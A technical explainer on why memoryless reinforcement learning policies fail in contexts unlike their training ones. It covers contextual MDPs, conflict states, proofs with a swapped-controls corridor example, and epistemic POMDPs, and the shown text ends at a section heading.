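# Why reactive reinforcement learning policies degrade in contexts unlike those they were trained in

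## Policies, contexts and the gap between training and test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in fusion experiments. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a reactive policy, chooses each action from the current observation alone, with no memory of earlier events.

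Reactive reinforcement learning policies often do well in the environments they were trained in and badly in others, sometimes even in very similar ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes policies that perform badly on slightly adjusted versions of their training environment, and policies that fail when only the random seed that sets up the start of the episode has changed. Two different things can go wrong here, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

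### States, observations and memory

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. A state describes the situation completely enough that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

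An agent that receives the full state loses nothing by being reactive, but most agents receive less. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets an observation computed from the state, and two different states can produce the same observation. The best policy therefore depends, in general, on the complete history of observations and actions. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) starts from this point but still aims to find good reactive policies, because history-based policies become unwieldy as episodes grow longer.

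*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) defines a reactive policy as one that always responds to the same observation with the same action, or with the same action probabilities if the policy randomises. The definition depends on the policy's input, not its size. A network with billions of weights is therefore reactive if its only input is the latest camera image. A ten-line program that keeps a counter is not reactive, because its action can also depend on the count.

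The boundary between reactive policies and policies with memory is less sharp in practice than in theory. The best-known Atari agents receive the last four frames stacked together, and a single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, class frame stacking as a truncated history, which is sufficient for some games. Frame stacking is therefore a short memory, so a result about strictly reactive policies does not necessarily apply to an agent that uses it. Recurrent networks and transformers can use much older observations.

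Hidden information does not always matter, because it may affect neither rewards nor dynamics, or it may duplicate something the agent can already see. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), a study of tasks in which several agents cooperate, therefore tests whether it matters. Its first diagnostic compares memory-based and reactive agents under matched training conditions, and its second measures how much the agents' actions depend on history. If memory brings no advantage, the current observation was probably enough.

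### The contextual MDP

An MDP describes one environment, so describing a policy that trains in some environments and acts in others requires a family of MDPs. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines such a family, and later work builds on its definition. A contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is a set of contexts, S and A are the shared states and actions, and M maps each context c to an MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. The context stays the same throughout an episode and may change between episodes.

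Hallak and colleagues' motivating case was a website. Visitors respond differently to the same page depending on their age, device and location, and the site often has no profile of a new visitor, so it has to infer the context from their clicks. Adding the visitor's type to the state would give an ordinary MDP, but Hallak and colleagues thought this a poor idea. Because the type never changes during a visit, the enlarged MDP splits into separate chains with no transitions between them, and the model no longer captures what the chains have in common.

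In other applications, the agent can observe the context. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) was motivated by medical treatment, where a patient's baseline measurements are available before the first decision. Kirk and colleagues cover both observed and hidden contexts by treating the context as part of an underlying state (s, c), where c is fixed within an episode and the agent may or may not observe it. A contextual MDP with a hidden context is therefore a POMDP. For example, a robot controller may receive every joint angle and velocity exactly and still be missing part of the state. The literature review in *Before We Adapt* (2026) confirms that this is still the usual framing.

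*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) gives an example with three states. In one context, action a₀ leads to state S₁, which gives a reward of 10. In a second context, a₀ leads to S₂, which gives a reward of 1, while the reward in S₁ is still 10. In a third, a₀ leads to S₁, but the reward there is now 1. The agent chooses its action in the same state each time, so a reactive policy that does not receive the context must treat all three contexts alike. A context-conditioned policy, which maps a state and a context to an action, can vary its action with the context.

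### What changes between contexts

Kirk and colleagues classify context changes by the part of the MDP they affect. Informally, these are changes in appearance, layout, goal and dynamics.

A change of appearance, such as new colours, another camera angle or a distracting background, alters the observation function but leaves the underlying task and the right action the same. A change of layout, such as moving the walls of a maze, alters the starting state and therefore the states the agent can reach. If the observation shows the walls, a reactive policy in principle has the information it needs, though that arrangement may not have appeared in training.

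Changing the goal changes the reward. In the gridworld that Benjamins and colleagues describe, an agent on an empty grid earns reward for moving towards a goal on its right. If the goal is on its left instead, the rewards for moving left and right switch, but the moves themselves work as before. A reactive policy can tell which direction is correct only if its observation includes the goal, so benchmarks that vary the goal generally have to show it to the agent.

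Changes in dynamics, such as stronger gravity or a floor that may have the friction of grass, concrete or ice, alter what actions do. A reactive policy is most likely to miss this kind of change. Irpan and Song note that in many popular tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, the observation contains only the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which a single reading of velocity does not reveal. A network that takes only one reading therefore cannot determine the strength of gravity, however well it is trained.

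Research has not covered the four kinds evenly. Among 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, with many varying more than one. Only one varied the dynamics alone, because repainting or rearranging a simulated world is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. As a result, researchers for years had more evidence about how policies handle new appearances and layouts than about how they handle new physics.

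### Two meanings of "disjoint"

Zero-shot evaluation measures how a policy performs in contexts it did not train in, with its weights frozen. In the framework of Kirk and colleagues, the researcher picks sets of training and test contexts, trains the agent in the first set for a fixed number of steps, and then measures its expected return in the second. A policy with memory can still adapt within an episode, and the formal definition specifies a history-based policy. Requiring the policy to be reactive therefore adds a restriction that zero-shot testing does not impose.

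Training and test contexts can be disjoint in two ways. They may be different samples from the same distribution, or the test contexts may lie outside the range that the training contexts span. Procgen, a suite of generated games, is roughly the first case, since agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the generator's full range. Irpan and Song call errors in the first case out-of-sample and errors in the second out-of-distribution, while many papers on control use the terms interpolation and extrapolation. Careful experiments now report results for both cases. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 training contexts, 20 interpolation contexts and 20 extrapolation contexts, with no context in more than one set.

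Braking illustrates the difference. A vehicle that locks its wheels at speed v on level ground slides a distance v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Suppose training covers friction from 0.5 to 1 under normal gravity. A reactive policy that always brakes at the distance required for friction 0.5 will stop in time on every training surface. It will also stop in time at friction 0.7, even if that value never came up in training. At friction 0.2, the vehicle needs two and a half times the distance it needs at 0.5, so it crashes. Both 0.7 and 0.2 are "unseen", but only 0.2 requires behaviour that the policy had no need to learn in training.

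Some test contexts fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues consider training contexts in which friction varies from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test context with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Despite the name, the shift can be large. The braking vehicle's stopping distance depends on the product of friction and gravity, which never fell below 0.5 in training and is now 0.25, so the vehicle needs twice the longest stopping distance required in training. Whether a test interpolates therefore depends on which quantity determines the right action, and this is not always clear from the parameter ranges. Extrapolation can also be harmless, since with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 the vehicle merely stops early.

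A common response is domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many randomly drawn contexts without giving it information about which one it is in. It became popular for moving robot policies from simulation to the real world, on the reasoning that if the simulated contexts are varied enough, reality will fall somewhere among them. In effect, it tries to turn extrapolation into interpolation. However, the policy must settle on behaviour that works well on average, as Biedenkapp (2026) puts it in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, and that behaviour is often suboptimal in any particular environment. For example, a vehicle that brakes early everywhere is safe on ice-free roads but needlessly slow on the best of them. Training also gets harder, and often needs many more samples, as the randomisation widens.

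### Two ways to measure the shortfall

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts).

The gap between training and test returns is easy to compute but can be misleading. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it performs equally badly everywhere. The gap also changes when the test contexts are simply harder or easier than the training ones. Benjamins and colleagues note this for the pendulum, a standard task in which a motor has to swing a pole upright and hold it there. Changing the physics can lower the best return that even an optimal agent can achieve, and in extreme cases can make the task impossible, so a fall in return under those conditions is not evidence against the policy.

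Their remedy is the optimality gap, which compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same context, and then averages over contexts:

OG(π) = E_c [G(c, π*) − G(c, π)],

where G(c, π) is the return of policy π in context c, and π* is optimal for that context. Suppose the best possible return is 100 in the training contexts and 60 in the test contexts, and a policy earns 90 and 55. Its generalisation gap is 35, which looks alarming. Its optimality gap is 10 in training and 5 in test, so in absolute terms it came closer to the best possible result in the contexts it had never met.

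The best possible return is usually unknown, so Benjamins and colleagues estimate it by training a separate specialist on each context. If a specialist falls short of the optimum, the estimated gap will be too small. Kirk and colleagues prefer to judge algorithms mainly by their test return on well-chosen problems, with the generalisation gap as a supplementary figure. That seems right, provided the test return is reported with some idea of what was achievable.

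### Conflict and novelty

These measures help separate the two failures. One is conflict, which Biedenkapp's toy example illustrates. It has two contexts and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 otherwise. If the policy cannot see the context and both contexts are equally common, every reactive policy earns one half on average, and more training will not help. Average reward is the same in training and at test, so the generalisation gap is zero, but the optimality gap is one half in both.

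Benad and colleagues give the example of a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. The same swipe now has the opposite effect, and a compromise between the two habits works on neither machine. They call such contexts non-overlapping, meaning that every policy without memory or context information falls substantially short in at least one of them. When contexts overlap, a single policy can do well in all of them. On a benchmark scale where 1 is the top of each task's return range, domain randomisation scored 0.71 on overlapping contexts and 0.41 on non-overlapping ones, averaged over training and test sets. An agent that received the context as an extra input scored the same 0.71 on overlapping contexts, but 0.74 on non-overlapping ones.

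The other failure is novelty. A single reactive policy could do well in every training and test context, but the agent has learned one that does well only in training. Its return drops at test by more than the difficulty of the test contexts explains. Irpan and Song argue that a fair test of generalisation should be of this type, with one policy that is optimal in every training and test context. Otherwise, a poor test score may only show that the agent lacked information. The two failures can overlap, because an unfamiliar context can leave the agent uncertain about which environment it is in even when it sees the full state. This situation is called an epistemic POMDP.

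The failure one observes also depends on which contexts were in the training set. An agent trained only on ordinary trackpads has an excellent training return but fails when tested on a reversed one, just as it would if novelty were the only problem. Adding the reversed trackpad to the training set tests that explanation. If novelty were the only problem, one reactive policy could now learn to handle both trackpads. It cannot, so the training return is poor too. Since a poor training return might only mean that the learning algorithm worked poorly, it is more informative to compare the agent with one that trains on the same contexts and receives the context as an input.

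## Proofs that one memoryless policy cannot serve conflicting contexts

A short proof shows that a reactive policy cannot handle both trackpads. It also shows that two contexts can cause this problem only if they require different actions in the same observed state, though that condition alone is not enough.

### Conflict states

Benjamins and colleagues call a policy optimal for a contextual MDP if it earns the highest possible return in every context. For some sets of contexts, no reactive policy meets this standard. In their three-state example, action a₀ earns 10 in the first context and 1 in the other two. If the alternative, a₁, earns 1 in the first context and 10 in the other two, a policy that picks a₀ with probability p has an expected return of 1 + 9p in the first context and 10 − 9p in each of the others. Raising p therefore increases the return in the first context but lowers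 it in the other two. If the contexts are equally common, the average return is 7 − 3p, which peaks at 7 when the policy always picks a₁ and earns only 1 in the first context. A policy that received the context as input could earn 10 in all three.

The general result concerns two contexts, c₁ and c₂. Either some reactive policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one conflict state, meaning a state that can arise in both contexts and in which they require different actions. The proof starts with a policy that is optimal in c₁ and tries to turn it into one that is optimal in both, state by state. There are three cases:

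1. The state can arise in both contexts, and the policy's action is not optimal in c₂. This is a conflict state.
2. The state can arise in both contexts, and the policy's action is optimal in c₂ as well. The new policy keeps that action.
3. The state can arise in only one context. The new policy takes the best action for that context, which costs nothing in the other because the agent never gets there.

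If there are no conflict states, these choices cover every state and form a single reactive policy that is optimal in both contexts. When two actions are optimal in c₁ but only one of them is optimal in c₂, the policy should choose that one. A state is a conflict state only if no action there is optimal in both contexts.

In their proof, Benjamins and colleagues also claim the converse, that a conflict state rules out a shared optimal policy. This is true if the policy must act optimally from every state that can arise. But they define optimality only by the return from the start of the episode, and under that definition the claim is too strong, because a conflict state rules out a shared optimal policy only when the agent cannot avoid it without losing return. For example, suppose a building's lift buttons are swapped in one context, but the stairs are faster in both. Standing in the lift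 is a conflict state, yet a policy that always takes the stairs is optimal in both contexts.

The theorem that follows is that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context. Suppose that no policy is optimal in both c₁ and c₂. A reactive policy that was optimal for the whole set of contexts would have to be optimal in each of them, which contradicts the assumption. Randomising does not help, because a randomised policy is optimal only if every action it might take is optimal. Now let the policy see the context. Each context is an ordinary MDP and so has an optimal policy π*_c, and the agent can use whichever one applies:

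π*(s, c) = π*_c(s).

This guarantees that a good policy exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it. With reversed controls, for example, the right action is the usual action multiplied by −1, so the policy has to multiply a function of the state by the context. Benad and colleagues prove that a standard ReLU network, which computes a piecewise linear function, cannot exactly represent the product of a state s and a context value z when the two are concatenated as input and both vary continuously. The mixed second derivative of s·z is 1 everywhere, while that of a piecewise linear function is 0 almost everywhere. The network can still approximate the product, and the limitation does not apply if the context is only ever +1 or −1.

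### How much a shared policy loses

The theorem does not quantify how much return a reactive policy loses. Benjamins and colleagues expect the optimality gap to grow as the contexts become more varied and have more effect on dynamics and rewards, but they do not calculate it. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gap for one kind of task. An agent moves through open space and earns a reward of 1 when it enters a circle around a goal, which ends the episode. The context is the goal's position, which the agent cannot see.

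Suppose there are N possible goals, far apart, and the agent starts in the middle of them. An informed agent reaches its goal in β steps, which is worth γ^β. An uninformed agent has to visit the goals in turn. It earns γ^β if the first goal it tries is the right one, at most γ^(β+d) if the second is, and at most γ^(β+2d) if the third is, where d is the smallest number of steps between two goals. Averaging over the N goals, a deterministic reactive policy earns at most this share of the informed agent's value:

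(1/N) · (1 − γ^(Nd)) / (1 − γ^d).

With four goals and γ = 0.99, the limit is 87% when the goals are 10 steps apart and 39% when they are 100 steps apart. As the distance grows, the limit falls towards 1/N, here 25%, which is what the agent would get by picking one goal and ignoring the rest.

Goals that are close together give the opposite result. If every goal lies inside every other goal's circle, the agent can head for the area that all the circles share. It wastes at most τ steps, the number needed to cross a circle's radius, and so keeps at least γ^τ of the best value. For τ = 5 and γ = 0.99 that is 95%, however many goals there are. In the same kind of task, hidden context can therefore reduce the value slightly or greatly, depending on how far apart the contexts are.

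Benad and colleagues build the size of the loss into their definition of non-overlapping contexts. They first rescale returns in each environment so that two fixed bounds become 0 and 1. A policy's regret in a context is its optimality gap there, measured in rescaled returns. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every reactive policy π has a regret of at least ε in at least one context:

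max_c [J̄_c(π*_c) − J̄_c(π)] ≥ ε,

where J̄_c is the rescaled return in context c and π*_c is optimal there. Otherwise the contexts overlap. In the three-state example, let a reward of 1 become 0 and a reward of 10 become 1. A policy that picks a₀ with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first context and p in the others. The larger of the two is never below ½, so the contexts are non-overlapping with ε = ½. In the building with the swapped lift buttons, the policy that takes the stairs has no regret in either context, so those contexts overlap despite the conflict state.

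The definition sets no minimum for ε, so contexts count as non-overlapping even if the unavoidable loss is tiny. With finitely many states, actions and contexts, the label means only that no reactive policy is optimal in all of them. The value of ε is more informative than the label, but it is hard to compute for a realistic task. Benad and colleagues describe their definition as conceptual, and they classify their own test environments by whether the contexts reverse or swap the controls and by how well strong agents without context information perform.

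### Reversed actuators

The clearest source of non-overlapping contexts is what Benad and colleagues call actuator inversion. A hidden sign c, either +1 or −1, multiplies every action before it takes effect:

P^c(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c·a).

Their lemma concerns a reactive policy that faces both signs equally often, as it would under domain randomisation. It compares each policy π with its mirror image −π, which takes action −a whenever π would take a. The lemma rests on three assumptions:

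- For every available action a, the opposite action −a is also available.
- A policy earns the same return with inverted actuators as its mirror image earns with normal ones, so J₋₁(π) = J₊₁(−π).
- A policy and its mirror image cannot both do well. For some number Δ, every reactive policy satisfies J₊₁(π) + J₊₁(−π) ≤ 2Δ.

It follows that no reactive policy can average more than Δ over the two contexts:

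½[J₊₁(π) + J₋₁(π)] = ½[J₊₁(π) + J₊₁(−π)] ≤ Δ.

If Δ is small compared with what an informed agent can earn in each context, domain randomisation cannot produce a good reactive policy.

The assumption of equal returns is mild. A policy with inverted actuators applies the same forces to the machine as its mirror image with normal ones, so both pass through the same states with the same probabilities. Their returns are equal if the reward depends only on the state and the size of the action, not its sign. Penalties for energy use usually meet this condition.

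The assumption that a policy and its mirror image cannot both do well is much stronger, and inversion alone does not guarantee it. In a corridor with a goal at each end, an agent that always presses right reaches a goal with either wiring, so the policy and its mirror image both achieve the best possible return. Δ is then as large as that return, and the lemma rules nothing out. Benad and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when reversing the actuators reverses progress on the task, as it does when there is a single goal. Applying the lemma to a particular task still requires finding Δ.

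### A corridor with swapped controls

We can work out the limit exactly in a small enough task. One example is a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4, where the agent starts in cell 2 and the goal is cell 4. The agent sees the number of its cell and presses a left or right button. Pressing into the wall at cell 0 leaves it where it is. In half the episodes the two buttons are swapped, and nothing the agent sees at the start shows whether they are.

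An informed agent needs 2 steps. An agent with memory can start by pressing right. If it lands in cell 3, it finishes in 2 steps. If it lands in cell 1, it switches buttons and finishes in 4, so it averages 3 steps.

A deterministic reactive policy can reach the goal in only one of the two contexts. If it presses right everywhere, it takes 2 steps with normal controls but pushes against the wall forever with swapped controls. Changing its action in cell 1 does not help, because the agent then moves to cell 2, presses right again and returns to cell 1. The best reactive policy presses left or right with equal probability in every cell and averages 14 steps.

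| Agent | Steps, normal controls | Steps, swapped controls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the context | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Has memory | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Reactive, always presses right | 2 | never arrives | infinite |
| Reactive, presses right 60% of the time | 7.5 | 32.2 | 19.9 |
| Reactive, presses at random | 14 | 14 | 14 |

To prove that 14 is the minimum, let mᵢ be the odds of a left move in cell i under normal controls, that is, the probability of moving left divided by the probability of moving right. In cell 0, "moving left" means bumping into the wall. Let hᵢ be the expected number of steps the agent takes to get from cell i to cell i + 1 for the first time. In cell 0 it keeps pressing until it moves right, so h₀ = 1 + m₀. In any other cell it may slip back and have to recover the lost ground, which gives

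hᵢ = 1 + mᵢ + mᵢhᵢ₋₁.

The expected time from the start to the goal is T = h₂ + h₃. Working upwards from h₀ gives

T = 2 + 2m₂ + 2m₂m₁ + m₂m₁m₀ + 2m₃ + 2m₃m₂ + 2m₃m₂m₁ + m₃m₂m₁m₀.

Every term except the constant 2 is a multiple of a product of odds. Swapping the buttons exchanges left and right moves, so each mᵢ becomes 1/mᵢ and each product x becomes 1/x. The average of x over the two contexts is therefore ½(x + 1/x), which is at least 1 because x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x ≥ 0. The coefficients of the seven products add up to 12, so the average time is at least 2 + 12 = 14.

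The average equals 14 only if every product is 1, which requires even odds in every cell. If the policy always presses the same button in some cell, the odds there are zero or infinite. Then in at least one context the agent may never arrive, so the expected time is infinite.

In terms of the actuator-inversion lemma, the return is minus the number of steps. The lemma's assumption about mirror images then follows from the inequality x + 1/x ≥ 2, with Δ = −14. Benad and colleagues require Δ to be non-negative, but their proof does not use this requirement.

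The penalty grows quickly with the length of the corridor. If the agent starts n steps from the goal and n steps from the cell by the wall, an informed agent needs n steps and an agent with memory averages n + 1. By the same argument, random pressing is still the best reactive policy, but it averages 3n² + n steps. For n = 10, the informed agent, the agent with memory and the reactive agent average 10, 11 and 310 steps.

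### When randomising helps

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that the best reactive policy may have to randomise. Its example has two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, button A moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of R, while button B leaves it in place and gives −R. In the second state, the buttons are swapped. An agent that can see the state earns R at every step, for a return of R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A deterministic reactive policy always presses the same button, so it earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Its return is therefore at least 2γR/(1 − γ) lower. A policy that picks either button with equal probability has an expected return of zero.

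With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for the informed optimum, −8 for the best deterministic reactive policy and 0 for the coin toss. Raising R makes the coin toss arbitrarily better than any deterministic reactive policy and arbitrarily worse than the informed optimum. Unlike a context, though, the hidden part of this problem changes every time the agent moves.

Even in the swapped corridor, whether randomising is better depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by γ for each step it takes. With γ = 0.99, random pressing is worth 0.88 and always pressing right is worth 0.49. With γ = 0.8, always pressing right is better, at 0.32 against 0.26, because late arrivals are worth so little. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, several papers have reported that randomised reactive policies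 do better than deterministic ones, but more recent experiments cast doubt on how general this is.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every POMDP has an optimal reactive policy that uses only a limited amount of randomness. But finding even the best deterministic reactive policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A reactive policy may therefore perform poorly because the search missed a good one.

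### Where the proofs stop applying

All of these arguments assume that the agent gets the same observation in contexts that require different actions. If a lamp lit up whenever the controls were swapped, "cell 2 with the lamp on" and "cell 2 with the lamp off" would be different observations, and a reactive policy could press a different button in each. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning agents usually cope with varied contexts this way, since observations often happen to encode the context, but they do not consider it a reliable way to avoid conflicts.

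If the corridor has a second row of cells below it, with up and down buttons that always work normally, the agent's position can reveal the context, as the lamp did. The agent presses right in the starting cell. If it lands in cell 3, it presses right again and reaches the goal in 2 steps. If it lands in cell 1, it moves down, presses left to travel right along the lower row, and comes up at the goal after 6 steps. This policy is deterministic and has no memory, and it averages 4 steps. It works because the agent never returns to the starting cell, so each cell it reaches after the first step belongs to only one context. In the one-row corridor, the agent has to go back through the starting cell to get from cell 1 to the goal.

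This affects how far Beukman and colleagues' result on hidden goals carries over to hidden dynamics. They consider a hidden rotation C that turns every action, so that s′ = s + Ca. Measuring position as C⁻¹s removes the rotation from the dynamics and moves the goal from g to C⁻¹g, which gives the hidden-goal problem their theorem covers. The algebra is correct, but the change of coordinates changes what the agent observes. After one step, an agent that sees its true position s is in a different place under each rotation. In open space, it can then generally reach the goal by a path that no other context uses, much as in the two-row corridor. The theorem applies to an agent that observes its position in the rotated coordinates, C⁻¹s.

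The proofs do not rule out policies with memory either. Benad and colleagues say that their lemma leaves open recurrent and transformer policies that infer the context from the episode's history. In the swapped corridor, a step counter is enough memory. The agent presses right on the first step. On the second, it presses right if it is in cell 3 and left if it is in cell 1. From the third step on, it presses left, because an agent that has not reached the goal after two steps must have swapped controls. This policy takes 2 steps with normal controls and 4 with swapped controls, which is the best an agent with full memory can do.

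The term "memoryless" is ambiguous. The policies in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* may change from one time step to the next, so the corridor proof does not cover them. Singh and colleagues do not count such policies as memoryless because they consider knowing how much time has passed a form of memory.

A lack of memory often hurts performance less in problems that were not built to contain a conflict. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) cites a maze by Littman in which the best reactive policy is arbitrarily worse than the best history-based one. But in 60% of the problems it tested, the best reactive policy came within 20% of the best history-based one.

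## Why an unfamiliar context hides information even when everything is visible

In the swapped corridor, the agent fails because it cannot see which way the buttons work. Agents also fail in new mazes even when they see the whole maze from above. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that these agents also lack information. A limited set of training contexts is consistent with several environments, so at test the agent does not know which one it is in, even if it observes the whole state.

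Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otters' enclosure unambiguously. The robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so following the map is the better strategy in every training zoo, and standard reinforcement learning selects it. But a new zoo has a new map, and the robot will misread some new maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to look through the windows.

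The map contains everything the robot needs, and even a reactive policy could use it. But the robot has not learned how to read this particular map, because its training maps are consistent with several ways of reading it. This uncertainty is called epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it.

### The epistemic POMDP

Let P(M) be a prior distribution over the environments the agent might face, and let D be the evidence from its training contexts. Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution P(M | D), the probability of each environment given that evidence. Each M is a complete contextual MDP, so it specifies what happens in every context, including those missing from training. For the zookeeper, each M is one way of matching maps to enclosures. The environments that are still possible after training all match the training maps to the same enclosures, but they may match a new map to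 different ones.

Ghosh and colleagues use this posterior to define the epistemic POMDP. Each episode works as follows:

1. Sample an environment M from P(M | D).
2. Let the agent act in M, showing it the state s at each step but never the identity of M.
3. Keep M fixed until the episode ends.

The full state is the pair (M, s), where M is the environment and s is the agent's state within it, and the agent observes only s. If two possible environments require different actions in the same s, the agent faces the kind of conflict that makes reactive policies fail in the swapped corridor. This conflict is between hypotheses about which environment the agent is in, so it can arise even if no two real contexts require different actions in the same state.

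An agent may see its context, as the zookeeper sees its map, and still be uncertain how the environment behaves in that context. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for any contextual MDP whose context the agent cannot see. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats an observable context as a requirement for resolving this kind of uncertainty.

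The epistemic POMDP is useful because a policy's return in it equals the policy's expected return at test:

J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D],

where J_po is the return in the epistemic POMDP and J_M is the return in environment M. The proof is short, because both sides average the same returns with the same posterior weights. The equality requires a well-specified prior, meaning one that matches the distribution from which the true environment comes. The policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP then has the highest expected test return of any policy, and is called Bayes-optimal.

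The equality holds on average over possible environments, so the return in the one true environment may be higher or lower. A follow-up paper, *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022), also stresses that the epistemic POMDP is an interpretation, not a physical environment. The agent always acts in an ordinary MDP.

### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A correct guess earns 0 and a wrong guess earns −1. If the episode ended after one guess, this would be ordinary image classification.

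In one experiment, a DQN agent, which estimates the future return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, trained on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess for a test picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended, because the picture had not changed. Poor exploration cannot explain this result, since the agent's stored experience included every possible guess for every training picture from the start. Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that even completely random guessing would eventually find the right answer.

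The researchers compared DQN with two agents that change their guess after a wrong one. The first copies DQN's first guess and, if it is wrong, chooses at random from all ten categories from then on. The second guesses the categories in the order ranked by a separately trained classifier. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better than DQN on the test pictures.

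A rough calculation shows how much changing a wrong guess can help. If the first guess is right for 80% of test pictures, an agent that keeps repeating a wrong guess averages 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the average to about 1.8. Ruling out each wrong category reduces it to between 0.2, if the second guess is always right, and 1.8, if the right category always comes last.

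The researchers wrote the two alternative strategies by hand, so the experiment shows that better policies exist, but not that training would find them. Standard training does little to encourage them, because once the agent gets every training picture right at the first attempt, a good second guess no longer increases its reward.

For the same reason, adding memory to the network may not help. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it could not see. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. Their explanation is that such an agent can use its memory to work out which training maze it is in and then follow a memorised route.

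Ghosh (2021) describes a similar failure in mazes that the agent sees from above. If the agent misreads a new maze and walks into a wall, its view doesn't change, so it walks into the wall again.

### The best guesses with and without memory

Suppose the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture: shirt (probability 0.7), coat (0.2) and dress (0.1). Without discounting, the agent aims to minimise the expected number of wrong guesses.

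With memory, the best strategy is to guess the labels in order from most to least likely. It makes no wrong guesses if the picture shows a shirt, one if it shows a coat and two if it shows a dress, so it averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 wrong guesses. Repeating a failed guess would waste a turn, and trying a less likely label before a more likely one would raise the average.

A memoryless policy chooses each label y with a fixed probability π(y). If y is the right label, the agent makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before choosing it. Weighting by the probability p(y) that y is right gives the expected number of wrong guesses:

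W(π) = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1.

Because the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ p(y)/π(y) = [Σ p(y)/π(y)] · [Σ π(y)] ≥ [Σ √p(y)]².

The two sides are equal only when π(y) is proportional to √p(y), so the best memoryless policy samples labels in these proportions. The appendix to *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* derives this rule with Lagrange multipliers. Here the policy chooses shirt 52% of the time, coat 28% and dress 20%. The square roots add up to about 1.60, so it makes about 1.60² − 1 = 1.56 wrong guesses on average.

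| Policy | Wrong guesses if shirt | If coat | If dress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Shirt first, then random | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| In proportion to √p | 0.91 | 2.58 | 4.06 | 1.56 |
| In proportion to p | 0.43 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Each label equally often | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always shirt | 0 | never ends | never ends | infinite |

Sampling labels in proportion to p is no better than sampling them uniformly, since both policies average d − 1 wrong guesses for any number of labels d. Proportional sampling chooses unlikely labels so rarely that the agent takes a long time to reach them when they are right. The square-root rule corrects for this.

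A policy that always guesses "shirt" never gets the right answer in 30% of cases. With the experiment's limit of 20 guesses, it would average 0.3 × 20 = 6 wrong guesses. Standard training still produces this policy, because the most probable label is the agent's best estimate of the right answer.

### Policies that suit one possible environment

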